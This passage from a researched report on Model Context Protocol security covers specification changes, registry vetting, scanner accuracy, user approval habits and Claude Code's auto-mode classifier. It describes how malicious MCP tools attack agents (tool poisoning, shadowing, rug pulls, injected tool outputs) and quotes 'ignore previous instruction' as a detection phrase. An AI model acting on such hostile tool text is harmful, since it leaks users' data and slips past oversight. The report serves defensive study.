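In technical standards, "must" marks a requirement, while "should" marks a recommendation that developers may set aside for good reason. MCP servers must validate their inputs, control access, limit how often callers can use a tool and sanitise their outputs. Hosts should ask users to confirm sensitive operations, show them the inputs before calling a tool, check results before passing them to the model and log the calls. A person should always be able to refuse a tool call.

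This division of duties works for honest servers, whose developers need to know what hosts expect of them. It does little against a malicious server, because the attacker will ignore the duties that bind servers, and the duties that would protect the user are only recommendations. The hosts that passed unfiltered tool outputs to the model in Zhao and colleagues' tests ignored a recommendation but broke no rule.

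A server's author can add annotations to a tool that describe how it behaves, for example that it only reads data. The protocol requires hosts to treat these annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but each host decides which servers to trust.

A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's blog discusses a proposal for labels that show which of the lethal trifecta's three abilities a tool has. A host could then stop one session from combining all three, but a malicious author can leave a label off. The labels would be more reliable if the host also ran the server in a sandbox that blocked anything the author had not declared. Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter*, which the project's security group adopted in June 2026, lists as an open question whether such declarations are "hints or contracts".

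### What the July 2026 revision changed

The revision of 28 July 2026 was the specification's fifth release, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Earlier releases had tightened some rules on access tokens, strings of characters that let a program use an account. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025), from the June 2025 revision, notes that servers must not accept a token issued for another service and pass it on. Otherwise, a thief with a stolen token could reach the other service through the server, and that service's logs might point to the wrong caller.

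**Sessions.** The largest change in July, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), was to make the protocol stateless. Previously, a remote server could give the host a session identifier to attach to every later request, and anyone who stole the identifier could pose as the user. Now each request is self-contained, so there is no session identifier to steal.

A server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping basket, instead issues a reference called a handle, which the model passes back in later calls. Attackers can steal or guess handles too. The Model Context Protocol's current *Security Best Practices* therefore forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as proof of identity and advises them to tie each handle to a logged-in user. A server without logins can't do this, so anyone who has the handle can use it.

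**Questions to the user.** Servers may now send a question to the user only while they are handling a request from the host. Earlier versions only recommended this, according to the Model Context Protocol project's announcement of the release candidate in May. The server answers a tool call by stating what it needs, and the host collects the answer and repeats the call. This prevents prompts that are unconnected to any host request, but the fake lottery form described earlier would still work, because the restaurant tool could open it during a booking. The specification's example of the new mechanism is a weather tool that asks for the user's GitHub username. That request is correctly formatted, and only the user or the host can judge whether a weather tool should ask for it.

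**Logins.** When a user connects a remote server to one of her accounts, an authorisation server checks her login and gives the host a code, which the host exchanges for an access token. A host may use many authorisation servers. In a mix-up attack, an attacker who runs one of them tries to get the host to send that server a code issued by another. To prevent this, authorisation servers should now include their identity with each code, and hosts must check it. Hosts must also keep the credentials they receive from each authorisation server separate.

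The Model Context Protocol changelog requires hosts to check the identity only if it is present, and only advises the honest authorisation server to supply it. This is more limited than the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's release announcement, which describes the check as closing the hole. The maintainers expect a later version to make hosts reject codes without the identity.

Authorisation can also limit the damage from a deceived agent whose access is too broad, like the one in the GitHub demonstration. The project's guidance recommends starting with minimal permissions and asking for more when a task needs them. But if a server doesn't specify which permissions it needs, the host is told to request every permission the server lists and leave the choice to the authorisation server and the user.

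A malicious server can exploit the login process because the server supplies web addresses that the host will fetch or open. An address could point to a service inside a company's network or contain a command for the user's machine. The guidance requires hosts to accept only ordinary web addresses for the login page and never to open them through a command line. These rules are useful because the host can enforce them however the server behaves.

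**Deprecated features.** The July revision deprecates sampling, which lets servers send requests to the user's model. Removing it would stop the fake poem generator from having the user's model write advertising, but deprecated features keep working for at least twelve months, and removing one requires a separate proposal. The revision also deprecates the Roots and Logging features and an older way for hosts to register with authorisation servers.

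**Interfaces declared in advance.** MCP Apps, an official extension, lets a server supply interactive panels, such as forms and dashboards, which the host displays in a sandboxed frame. Tools declare the templates for these panels in advance, so a host can review them before anything runs. Actions that a panel starts go through the same consent process as other tool calls. A review could catch a template that asks for a government ID number but could miss deceptive content that the server adds to an approved template later.

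None of these changes affects how a tool's description reaches the model, so tool poisoning and shadowing work as before. They also don't stop harmful code in a server. Rug pulls remain possible too. A new rule forbids a server from showing different tools on different connections, but the list may still change over time, and a host that sees a new description can't tell whether the server broke the rule or its author published an update.

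### Has the revision moved the work to developers?

In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri argue that the revision leaves server developers and platform operators to make security decisions that the protocol used to enforce. They work for Akamai, which sells security products, and based their analysis on the release candidate. They point out that developers now have to protect their own handles, and that the specification tells them to verify the data that hosts send back but sets no standard method. Hosts can also attach information to any message, such as a claim to be an administrator, and nothing in the protocol proves that the information is true.

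They are right about the extra work, but probably overstate how much the protocol enforced before. The NSA had already complained that the protocol left it to each developer to link a session to an identity. Nwodo and Garg (2026), writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, also observe that not every implementation derived identity from sessions. Systems that did rely on sessions to establish identity now need a replacement.

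Most of the new risks that Zavodchik and colleagues describe also come from attackers who call an honest server. For instance, an attacker might guess another user's handle, or start many long background jobs and disconnect. These are serious problems for the server's operator, but they make little difference to a user whose server is itself malicious. The exception is MCP Apps, where an attacker could use a compromised panel to show the user fake prompts and steal the data it displays.

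### The NSA's criticisms

The NSA concluded that MCP's security was "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". Its guidance cites the November 2025 version of the specification, and the July revision answers only some of its criticisms:

| NSA criticism | Position after the July revision | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication is optional, and many products omit it | Login checks are stricter, but servers can still operate without logins | No |
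| Hosts and servers can't exchange role permissions when they connect | A server may list only the tools that the caller's credentials allow, but the changelog adds no exchange of roles | Partly |
| Sessions can be hijacked, and no rules require tokens to expire or be replaced | Sessions are gone and credentials are tied to their issuer, but the changelog adds no required token lifetime | Partly |
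| A trusted server can change without new approval | Servers should notify hosts that subscribe to changes in the tool list, but hosts don't have to ask the user again | No |

The first three criticisms are mainly about protecting servers and accounts from unauthorised callers. Compulsory logins would let a server identify its users, but users still couldn't tell whether the server was malicious, since a malicious server can require a login too.

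The fourth matters most for malicious tools, because it describes a rug pull. The protocol could require hosts to store the approved description and ask for approval again when it changes, as Willison and others have recommended. This rule would still not detect a change to a remote server's code, and frequent harmless updates would produce many warnings. The security group's charter lists how to handle changes after approval as an open question.

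The NSA also objected that MCP lets servers make requests of the programs that connect to them, reversing the usual arrangement. The July revision largely addresses this objection by limiting when servers can make these requests and by deprecating sampling.

### The dispute over launching local servers

A host starts a local server by running a command from its settings, then exchanges messages with it through the server's standard input and output (stdio). In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported that MCP's official software kits run whatever command they receive. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this "an architectural design decision" rather than a coding error, and argues that every developer who uses the kits inherits the danger.

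The command runs even if it doesn't start an MCP server. As flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* explains, the kit launches the program and only then checks whether it responds like a server.

The danger is greatest when someone other than the machine's owner can influence the settings. Some web applications let users enter the details of an MCP server and then pass those details to the launcher, so a stranger could run commands on the company's machine. In the code editor Windsurf, injected text could cause a command to run without any action by the user. OX also names Cursor, Claude Code and other coding tools as vulnerable, but says they all required some user interaction.

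OX reports that it ran commands on six live production platforms. Its estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable servers is less certain, because a server built with the kits is exposed in this way only if an attacker can reach its launch settings. Three of the ten affected products that OX listed had been patched.

OX wanted Anthropic to restrict the official kits to a list of approved commands, or to commands declared in a manifest. By OX's account, Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour "expected". It replied that the stdio design was a secure default and that developers were responsible for sanitising input.

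The maintainers defend the underlying design in Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, arguing that "a malicious server already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". The policy adds that stdio "is not a sandbox", and that anyone who runs servers with reduced privileges has to enforce the isolation. OX's strongest cases involve web applications that pass a stranger's input to the launcher, and the policy doesn't discuss these.

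The maintainers are right that a launcher has to run programs, and that someone who installs a malicious server has already let the attacker in. A list of approved commands would also give limited protection, because many servers start through general tools that download and run packages, and an attacker can use those tools to run something else. OX's own findings include a product, Upsonic, whose list failed in this way.

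OX has the better argument about defaults. When at least ten products make similar mistakes with the same kit, telling each developer to be careful is a poor remedy. A kit that blocked launch settings from outside sources unless the developer deliberately allowed them would prevent many of these mistakes, but it would not protect a user who chose to install a malicious server.

The project's guidance makes hosts responsible. A host that offers one-click installation must show the user the full command, warn that it will run code and get their approval. The host should also run the server in a sandbox. The July changelog lists no change to how the kits launch local servers.

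### What a signature proves

Anyone can call a server "official-paypal-server", because the specification doesn't require servers to have a verified identity. It also warns hosts not to tell servers apart by their stated names, since two servers may share one. The security group is considering a draft proposal called Attested Tool-Server Admission. More broadly, the group wants hosts to confirm that a server is what it claims to be before they use it, for example by checking signed statements.

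An author uses a private key to create a digital signature for a particular text or file, such as a tool's description or a server's code. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made with that private key and that the content has not changed since.

Signing would help against impersonation. The developer of postmark-mcp could not have signed the package with Postmark's key, so a host that knew the real key could have warned users. But the host needs a reliable way to learn which key belongs to Postmark. It also needs a rule for unsigned packages, because if it accepts them, an attacker can leave the signature out.

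Signatures would also reveal changes made between the author and the user, such as by an intruder at a download site. They would give less protection when the attacker has taken over the author's own systems, as the Shai-Hulud worm did with legitimate publishers, because the attacker may also be able to use the author's private key.

A signature shows which key signed the content, but it can't show that the content is honest. The weather server's author could sign a description that tells the model to send all mail through a "relay" address, and it would pass the signature check. He could also sign an honest version in March and a malicious one in April, so signatures wouldn't stop a rug pull by the original author. The NSA recommends signing individual messages and giving them an expiry time, which would stop others from altering or replaying them but wouldn't stop the server from sending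 a false forecast.

A verified identity still has some deterrent value. If a company's name is attached to a malicious tool, victims know whom to pursue, and hosts can block everything signed with the same key. An anonymous attacker loses little when a key is blocked, because he can create a new one in seconds.

The July revision favours a system in which a host identifies itself with a document at a web address, showing that its developer controls that domain. According to the project's guidance, this can't prove which program on the user's machine is receiving the login code. Malware can give the address of a well-known host's document, and the user will see that host's name on the approval page.

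To vouch for a tool's behaviour, someone other than its author would have to examine the tool and sign the exact version they examined. The signature would be only as reliable as the examination. For a remote server, the examiner would also need assurance that the operator was running the same code.

The next revision is due on 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026). Proposals normally have to be final two and a half months before a release or wait for a later one. When the security group adopted its charter in June 2026, its only formal proposal on server identity was still a draft.

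## Can registries keep malicious servers out?

A registry could examine each server once, before listing it, and save thousands of users from doing it themselves. Registries differ widely in how much checking they attempt.

### What registries check

Open listings such as MCP.so, Smithery and Glama accept submissions from anyone. Many are only indexes and don't host the servers' code. When Li and Gao collected servers from four indexes in mid-2025, 99% of the entries pointed to public repositories on GitHub, where a server's author can change the code without telling the registry.

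The official MCP Registry, which is still in preview, requires publishers to prove that they control the GitHub account or web domain in their server's name. The developer of postmark-mcp could not have used Postmark's domain there, but he could have listed the same package under his own account.

The MCP Registry leaves security scanning to the sites that store the packages, such as npm, and to other sites that reuse its list. Its maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but they keep servers with security vulnerabilities. They advise users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". Package sites don't block all malicious packages either. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which 74.8% of malicious packages on PyPI, the main repository for Python software, reached end users.

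Some model providers run smaller, curated directories. Anthropic's directory for Claude listed over 950 servers in July 2026, about a twentieth of the number in the official registry. Anthropic scans each submission automatically and by default lists it under the label "Community". It then selects servers that look especially useful and gives them a slower review, in which people test every tool, before labeling them "Verified".

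Anthropic says verification "isn't a security audit", and a server's developer can change its tools after verification. But an apparently older version of the page, Anthropic's *Connector verification*, described verified servers as reviewed "for quality and security".

Anthropic's rules against poisoned descriptions prohibit those that tell Claude to use tools the user didn't request, interfere with other tools or contain hidden instructions. If properly enforced, these rules would exclude both the calculator that requested a private key and the weather tool that rerouted mail. The directory also excludes servers that transfer money, which limits the damage if a malicious server gets in.

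Developers must label each tool as read-only or destructive, and Claude can run read-only tools without asking the user each time. An attacker might therefore avoid a confirmation step by labeling a destructive tool as read-only, unless the review catches the false label.

### What gets past them

For *Beyond the Protocol*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) submitted a test server to Smithery, MCP.so and Glama. Its weather tool called a suspicious function that was buried deep in the code and had a name one letter different from that of a harmless function. The documentation stated that the server simulated malicious behaviour. All three sites accepted the server, and Glama labelled it "safe to use".

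The suspicious function did nothing harmful, so a scanner looking for harmful code would have found nothing, and the trial doesn't show that real malware would have passed. But apparently nobody asked questions, though anyone who read the documentation would have had reason to.

An attacker may not need to submit a listing, because they can take over an abandoned one. GitHub lets anyone register the name of a deleted account after 90 days. Li and Gao found 212 listings that pointed to deleted accounts whose names were available, and another 304 that pointed to renamed accounts whose old names were free. Whoever registered one of these names could put a new server at the address in the listing. The official registry's check on publishers might not prevent this, since the attacker would control the account.

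Li and Gao also found five working GitHub access tokens that developers had accidentally included in their listings on MCP.so. An attacker could use such a token to alter an honest developer's server. MCP.so didn't reply to Li and Gao's report, but when they checked again, only one token remained and it had expired.

Attackers could use these openings, but when Li and Gao searched the four indexes for suspicious tool descriptions, they found only 18 servers, most of them demonstrations. Their search relied on phrases such as "ignore previous instruction" and attention-seeking tags, so it would have missed a poisoned description written as ordinary advice.

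Attackers have run campaigns on registries for skills, the packages of instructions and code that agents load. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that investigators traced at least 1,184 malicious skills on the marketplace ClawHub to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Publishing a skill there required only a text file and an account more than a week old. The attackers also inflated download counts and ratings to move their skills up the rankings.

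Anthropic's directory also ranks servers by use, and Claude can suggest any listed server in conversation. Anthropic screens servers better than ClawHub did, but a malicious server that passed the screening could reach users who had never searched for a server.

### How well scanners work

Zhao and colleagues tested two popular scanners on 120 malicious servers they had generated, ten for each of their twelve categories of attack. One of the scanners, Invariant Labs' mcp-scan, mainly examines tool descriptions and the flow of information between tools. It flagged four of the 120 servers, all with poisoned tool descriptions.

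The other scanner, AI-Infra-Guard from the Chinese company Tencent, has a language model read the server's code and settings. With GPT-4o as that model, it did much better in most categories:

| Where the attack was | Servers flagged, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Startup code | 10 |
| Code behind resources | 10 |
| Code behind templates | 10 |
| Configuration | 8 |
| Code behind tools | 7 |
| Resource output | 7 |
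| Template description | 5 |
| Tool description | 4 |
| Tool output | 2 |
| Server name and documentation | 0 |
| Resource description | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues also report weak results for template outputs. They list template descriptions among the scanner's strengths in the text, but their table shows only five out of ten for these descriptions. They probably meant to list the code behind templates instead.

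The scanner AI-Infra-Guard flagged 45 of the 50 servers that attacked through configuration or code. Scanning is most useful against these attacks because safety training helps least when the model has nothing to refuse. Attacks through tool outputs are the worst case, since they succeeded in every host test and the scanner caught only two in ten.

The test servers varied less than you would expect from their number, because Zhao and colleagues built them from a small set of parts, including five malicious launch commands and seven pieces of malicious startup code. Catching all ten servers with malicious startup code therefore required recognising at most seven different pieces.

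Each AI-Infra-Guard scan cost about $0.50 and took around ten minutes, and the results varied between runs. The scans seem affordable for a registry, though Zhao and colleagues consider them costly and slow. Scanning all 18,966 servers that were in the official registry at the end of July 2026 would have cost about $9,500, and many scans could run at once. Scanners such as mcp-scan have to start the server, so the registry also needs a sandbox.

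### False alarms

Zhao and colleagues tested the scanners only on malicious servers, so their results don't show how often a scanner would reject a harmless one. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured both how often detectors miss malicious tools and how often they flag harmless ones. They tested six detectors on 1,300 small malicious tools, 5,727 real tools with malicious code added, and 1,147 repositories of ordinary tools. The malicious code covered 13 kinds of harm, such as stealing files, deleting data and using up the machine's computing power.

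VirusTotal combines many antivirus programs, while Bandit and Semgrep look for risky patterns in code. The other three detectors were designed for agents' tools. These are the overall rates:

| Detector | Small malicious tools missed | Real tools with malicious code missed | Ordinary repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | Nearly 100% | 0% |
| Semgrep | 99% | 57% | 17% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 85% | 63% | 36% |
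| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | 1% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 59% | 63% | 38% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| Flagged by any of the six | 26% | 8% | 66% |

Bandit flags most ordinary repositories, as the last column shows, so it would often flag a real tool whether or not anyone had added malicious code. Its apparent lead in the other columns is therefore weak evidence that it is the best detector. Hu and colleagues inspected 200 of the ordinary tools flagged by at least one detector and found nothing explicitly malicious.

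The test put VirusTotal at a disadvantage because antivirus programs are best at recognising malware that someone has already reported, and all of this code was new. For safety, the code also sent stolen data to an address on the test machine, so there was no known criminal address to recognise.

The detectors did better on some harms than others. Cisco's scanner missed only 5% of the small tools that sent the user's request and the agent's actions to an outside address, but it missed all of the small tools that overused the processor. The scanner may be more useful than its average suggests for a registry mainly concerned with theft.

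False alarms matter so much because malicious tools are rare. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or about 16 in every 10,000. If the same proportion of servers were malicious and the detectors performed as they did on Hu and colleagues' altered tools, Cisco's scanner would find about 6 of the 16 malicious servers in every 10,000 and wrongly flag about 60 honest ones. All six detectors together would find about 15 but wrongly flag more than 6,500. A registry could have people review 60 servers, but probably not 6,500.

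Liu and colleagues' method shows how to make the work manageable. They used pattern matching, helped by a language model, to narrow 98,380 skills to 4,287 suspect skills. They ran these in isolated containers with fake passwords and keys as bait, and two people then reviewed the 762 that did something suspicious. The process would still miss a skill that matched no pattern, or one that waited longer than the 60-second limit before doing anything.

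Newer scanners have not removed the trade-off. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), 93.2% of the skills that Snyk Agent Scan flagged were malicious, but the scanner found only 28.7% of the malicious skills. The study also examined 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories. Of these, 86.3% contained instructions for the user or agent to install something else first, so a scanner that checks only the skill may miss the malware.

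Another approach is to compare a tool's description with what its code does. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) applied this to 2,214 servers, found that mismatches were widespread, and urged registries to make the comparison before listing a server. The comparison could have caught the undeclared blind-copying of emails in postmark-mcp. But many mismatches will come from careless documentation, and the comparison could miss shadowing, which needs no malicious code.

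### Changes after listing

A review before listing covers only the version the reviewer examined, so it can't prevent a rug pull. A registry can respond by approving one exact version, identified by its hash, and reviewing every later version before listing it. This protects users only if their hosts install the approved version instead of the latest one.

Registries can't detect changes to a remote server's program by reviewing new versions or comparing package hashes. The operator can replace the program without changing its address or descriptions, and the registry receives no new version or package to check.

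A registry that monitors servers after listing them must first decide when to check them again. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official registry for 89 days as it grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers. About 12% of entries changed within 30 days, and about 3% changed their description. The most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of all changes, so a registry that watched only those would miss the other 39%.

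Rechecking only the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past would have caught about 10% of those whose descriptions changed next. Many of the servers it missed were new, and most established servers had no earlier description change to go by. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes, with a regular sweep of the whole registry. By the end of the study, that would have meant about 39 changed descriptions a day, which is little work for software. However, these descriptions were the registry's short summaries. To detect tool poisoning, a registry would also have to connect to each server and check the tool descriptions that a model reads.

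Changes to the tools themselves are common too. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that developers had modified or retired 54.6% of the tools in its sample by the latest version, so a registry's alerts about tool changes, like a host's, would mostly concern routine updates.

A registry can also test behaviour directly, by sending a server the same requests again and comparing the answers. In a trial described in *ProbeID* (2026), 12 tools gave different answers after 24 hours, but only four had clearly changed by more than their usual variation. Some answers are supposed to change, such as a weather server's air-quality readings.

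Even reinstalling the same version didn't always produce the same behaviour. When the researchers reinstalled four servers at the versions they had recorded, three tools behaved differently, possibly because the servers relied on other packages that had changed. Repeated requests also can't reveal a server's hidden actions, so postmark-mcp would have passed.

Live tests also require access to the server. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of servers on the open internet, had to leave out those that returned login errors. Anthropic avoids this problem by requiring developers to provide a test account. Its directory terms authorise security testing, and it promises ongoing reviews after the initial one, but its policy gives no schedule for them. It also advises users to watch for unexpected changes themselves.

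### Removing malicious servers

Registries remove malicious listings when someone reports them. Maintainers took down all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported. The number of victims depends on how long removal takes, but reliable figures on this are hard to find. A public database of malicious packages listed postmark-mcp nine days after the malicious release, and the developer, rather than the registry, deleted the package.

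Attackers can also republish the same malicious skill under new names and accounts. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found them doing this on ClawHub, where its scan confirmed 76 malicious skills. Some were still available when the paper came out. Removing one listing at a time does little to stop republishing, so a registry also needs to search for copies and block the accounts behind them.

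Removing a server from an index leaves its code on GitHub or npm and doesn't affect copies that people have already installed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that hosts keep a list of known malicious servers and refuse to run them. The official registry already provides some of the data this requires. When its maintainers remove a server, they normally mark the entry "deleted" and leave it publicly readable, so a host could check its installed servers against those entries at each startup.

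## What can users and deploying organisations be expected to do?

Someone still has to install a malicious server that gets past a registry. That may be an individual adding a tool to her own assistant, or an organisation connecting agents to its customers' records. The individual has to judge each server herself, usually in the middle of other work, whereas an organisation can have specialists judge each one once for everyone. The organisation also controls the accounts and networks its agents use.

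Individuals are mostly left with two jobs: inspecting a server before they install it, and approving what the agent does with it.

### Inspecting a server

Song and colleagues tested how well people inspect servers. They asked 20 participants, mostly developers or researchers in software and AI, to choose servers for a travel-planning agent from an imitation registry of 13, four of which were malicious. Participants chose about three each, and 15 of the 20 chose at least one malicious server. Three servers picked at random would include at least one malicious server 71% of the time, so reading the descriptions seems to have given participants no protection.

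The researchers then revealed that four servers were malicious and asked participants to find them. One person found all four, and eight found none. Participants found 1.15 on average, while someone naming four servers at random would find about 1.2. The comparison is rough because the paper doesn't report how many servers each person named. The six participants who worked in security found 2.2 on average, compared with 0.7 for the others, though one of the six found none.

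Most participants looked for malicious servers by reading source code. Three used a language model to read it, which exposed some suspicious functions. One of the three said that models failed to detect shadowing because they treated the hostile instruction as an ordinary tool description.

The sample was small, and participants may have taken less care than they would with their own accounts because they knew the registry was a simulation. But they knew more about software than most users do, and in the second task they had a warning that real users don't get, so ordinary users would probably do no better.

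Users without expertise can look for a server on the website of the company that supposedly made it, a check that would have exposed postmark-mcp. They can also connect fewer servers and remove those they no longer use. Ratings and badges are less reliable, as Glama's label on the team's test server showed, but at least 14 of the participants said these would increase their trust.

### How carefully people approve actions

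Users approve nearly everything an agent asks to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a 93% approval rate for the company's coding agent, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most requests are for routine commands, so even a careful user would approve most of them. But a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests.

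Many developers admit that they don't read permission requests closely. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. In Song and colleagues' interviews, the only participant who had found all four malicious servers said they would "just approve everything by default" after the first few requests.

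Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to help. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about seven kinds of action, such as reading secrets or running destructive commands. They found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed the agent's code. Developers were most lax about access to the internet and connected tools, the access malicious servers exploit.

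Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

### Whether approval stops harmful actions

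Two experiments tested whether an approval prompt would stop a harmful action, which surveys can't show. In one, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that repeated prompts reduce attention.

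The testers had none of their own data at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces these prompts.

People did much better in the other experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who worked outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time. Nearly a third of their misses were on one of the seven, a phone call to confirm a flight, and they blocked the other six 68% of the time.

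The wording of the prompts may explain part of the gap between the two experiments. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, while Anthropic's testers had to recognise a dangerous command. Yan's participants also had more reason to stay alert, since more than a third of the actions were unrequested. A real user might go months without seeing a malicious request. Neither experiment included an attacker trying to make the request look innocent.

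### When a prompt helps

An approval prompt is most likely to help when it is rare, concerns one specific decision and shows the actual inputs to the tool call. If the doctored forecast led the Sacramento assistant to ask, "Forward Ana's last 40 messages to an address you have never used?", many users would probably stop, but far fewer would if it asked only "Allow mail tool?"

Users pay more attention to some requests than others. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They probably rejected some of those plans for being poor rather than dangerous, but they had evidently read them.

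Many approval prompts don't give users enough information to judge what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

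Even a good approval prompt can't help when the action it describes is the one the user wants. Someone using postmark-mcp would have seen the right recipient and message, and approved them. A prompt shown before a tool call also can't stop code that runs when the server starts.

### Approval and the user's authority

The case for keeping approval is that it preserves the user's authority. Forwarding Ana's messages could be an attack or an ordinary errand, and only the user knows which. Many people also want to be asked. In Salerno and colleagues' study, 22.4% of respondents refused to give blanket permission. In Yan's study, one group could set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules.

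The group that set rules was less well protected than the people who decided on every action, and blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions overall. Its members saw fewer prompts (10.9 versus 18), but when asked about an unrequested action they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the other group. Setting rules may have given them a false sense of security, although the study couldn't isolate the cause. The result also suggests that showing people fewer prompts isn't enough to make them careful.

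### Automated review

A second model can also review the agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive tool outputs or the agent's explanations, so hostile text in a forecast can't influence it directly. A fast check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one reviews them. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the host goes back to asking the user for approval.

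Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its main subscription plans in August 2026, and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps. It has published several error rates, the first three of them from an early version:

| What the classifier reviewed | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic staff | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
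| 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send out data | Missed 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | Missed 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after improvements | Missed 7% |

The classifier missed far fewer of the commands than the testers, who missed 86%. Its 17% miss rate is less certain because it is based on nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. This supports keeping users involved, since they are best placed to judge what they consented to. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully, and still recommends human review of high-stakes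 changes to production systems.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on, but only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks off, so this result is weak evidence of what auto mode adds. The results for OpenAI's Codex are more informative. With GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83% with automatic review. None of these attacks was adaptive.

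An automated reviewer can also hand difficult decisions back to the user, who may make the wrong choice. In Yan's third group, the reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

Individuals can reasonably be expected to check who publishes a server, leave automatic review on, and read the occasional request to send private data, spend money or delete something. It is unrealistic to expect them to recognise a poisoned tool description or read hundreds of commands a day.

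### What the NSA recommends to organisations

An organisation can decide in advance what its agents may reach, which relies less on people staying alert. The NSA's May 2026 guidance on MCP recommends the measures below, listed here in the order an organisation might take them. The guidance cites demonstrated attacks but doesn't measure how well its recommendations work, so the evidence in the last column comes mostly from tests described earlier.

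| Step | What the organisation does | Evidence that it works against malicious tools |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an inventory | Lists its agents and tools, with versions, patch history and known problems | None; general security practice |
| Choose maintained servers | Prefers supported projects, audits their code and runs them in-house where possible | Some for code scanning, none for maintenance |
| Divide tools by sensitivity of data | Keeps tools for public data apart from tools for private data | Indirect; the GitHub demonstration shows the danger of mixing them |
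| Limit outgoing connections | Uses a filtering proxy that allows only specified addresses | Direct but limited; blocking the network kept a stolen key from leaving |
| Sandbox tools | Denies each tool the files and networks it doesn't need | Direct; AgentBound blocked nine attacks |
| Validate inputs and outputs | Checks formats and ranges, and filters results for hostile text | Mixed; filters miss text that resembles a normal result |
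| Log calls | Records inputs and identities, and sends the logs to its security staff | None for prevention; logs help afterwards |
| Patch | Follows security advisories and installs fixes | None; general security practice |
| Scan the network | Looks for unauthorised, outdated or unprotected servers | None; general security practice |

A step can be useful even if no experiment has tested it. When Koi exposed postmark-mcp, an organisation with a good inventory could have found every affected machine that day, while one without an inventory might have gone on leaking mail from copies it had forgotten.

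Choosing maintained servers and patching them mainly protects against unintended flaws. Neither practice shows that a server's author is honest, and installing updates promptly would have delivered the malicious version of postmark-mcp sooner. An organisation can avoid this by installing only reviewed versions from an internal registry, which the NSA suggests setting up with the MCP Registry service.

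Organisations can divide tools by sensitivity more easily than individuals can, because their agents can have narrower jobs. For example, an agent that answers questions about customers' accounts does not need a weather server from an unknown developer. The NSA also advises caution about letting agents discover new tools while they are running, unless the organisation can verify where those tools come from.

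Network scans can find servers that accept connections over the network, but they can miss local servers that use stdio, which don't need to open a network port. To find these, an organisation has to check the hosts' settings on its staff's computers.

Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions. Some of the others may work for organisations that keep logs without telling them, but many agents probably run without a record that anyone could use to investigate an attack.

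### What the joint government guidance adds

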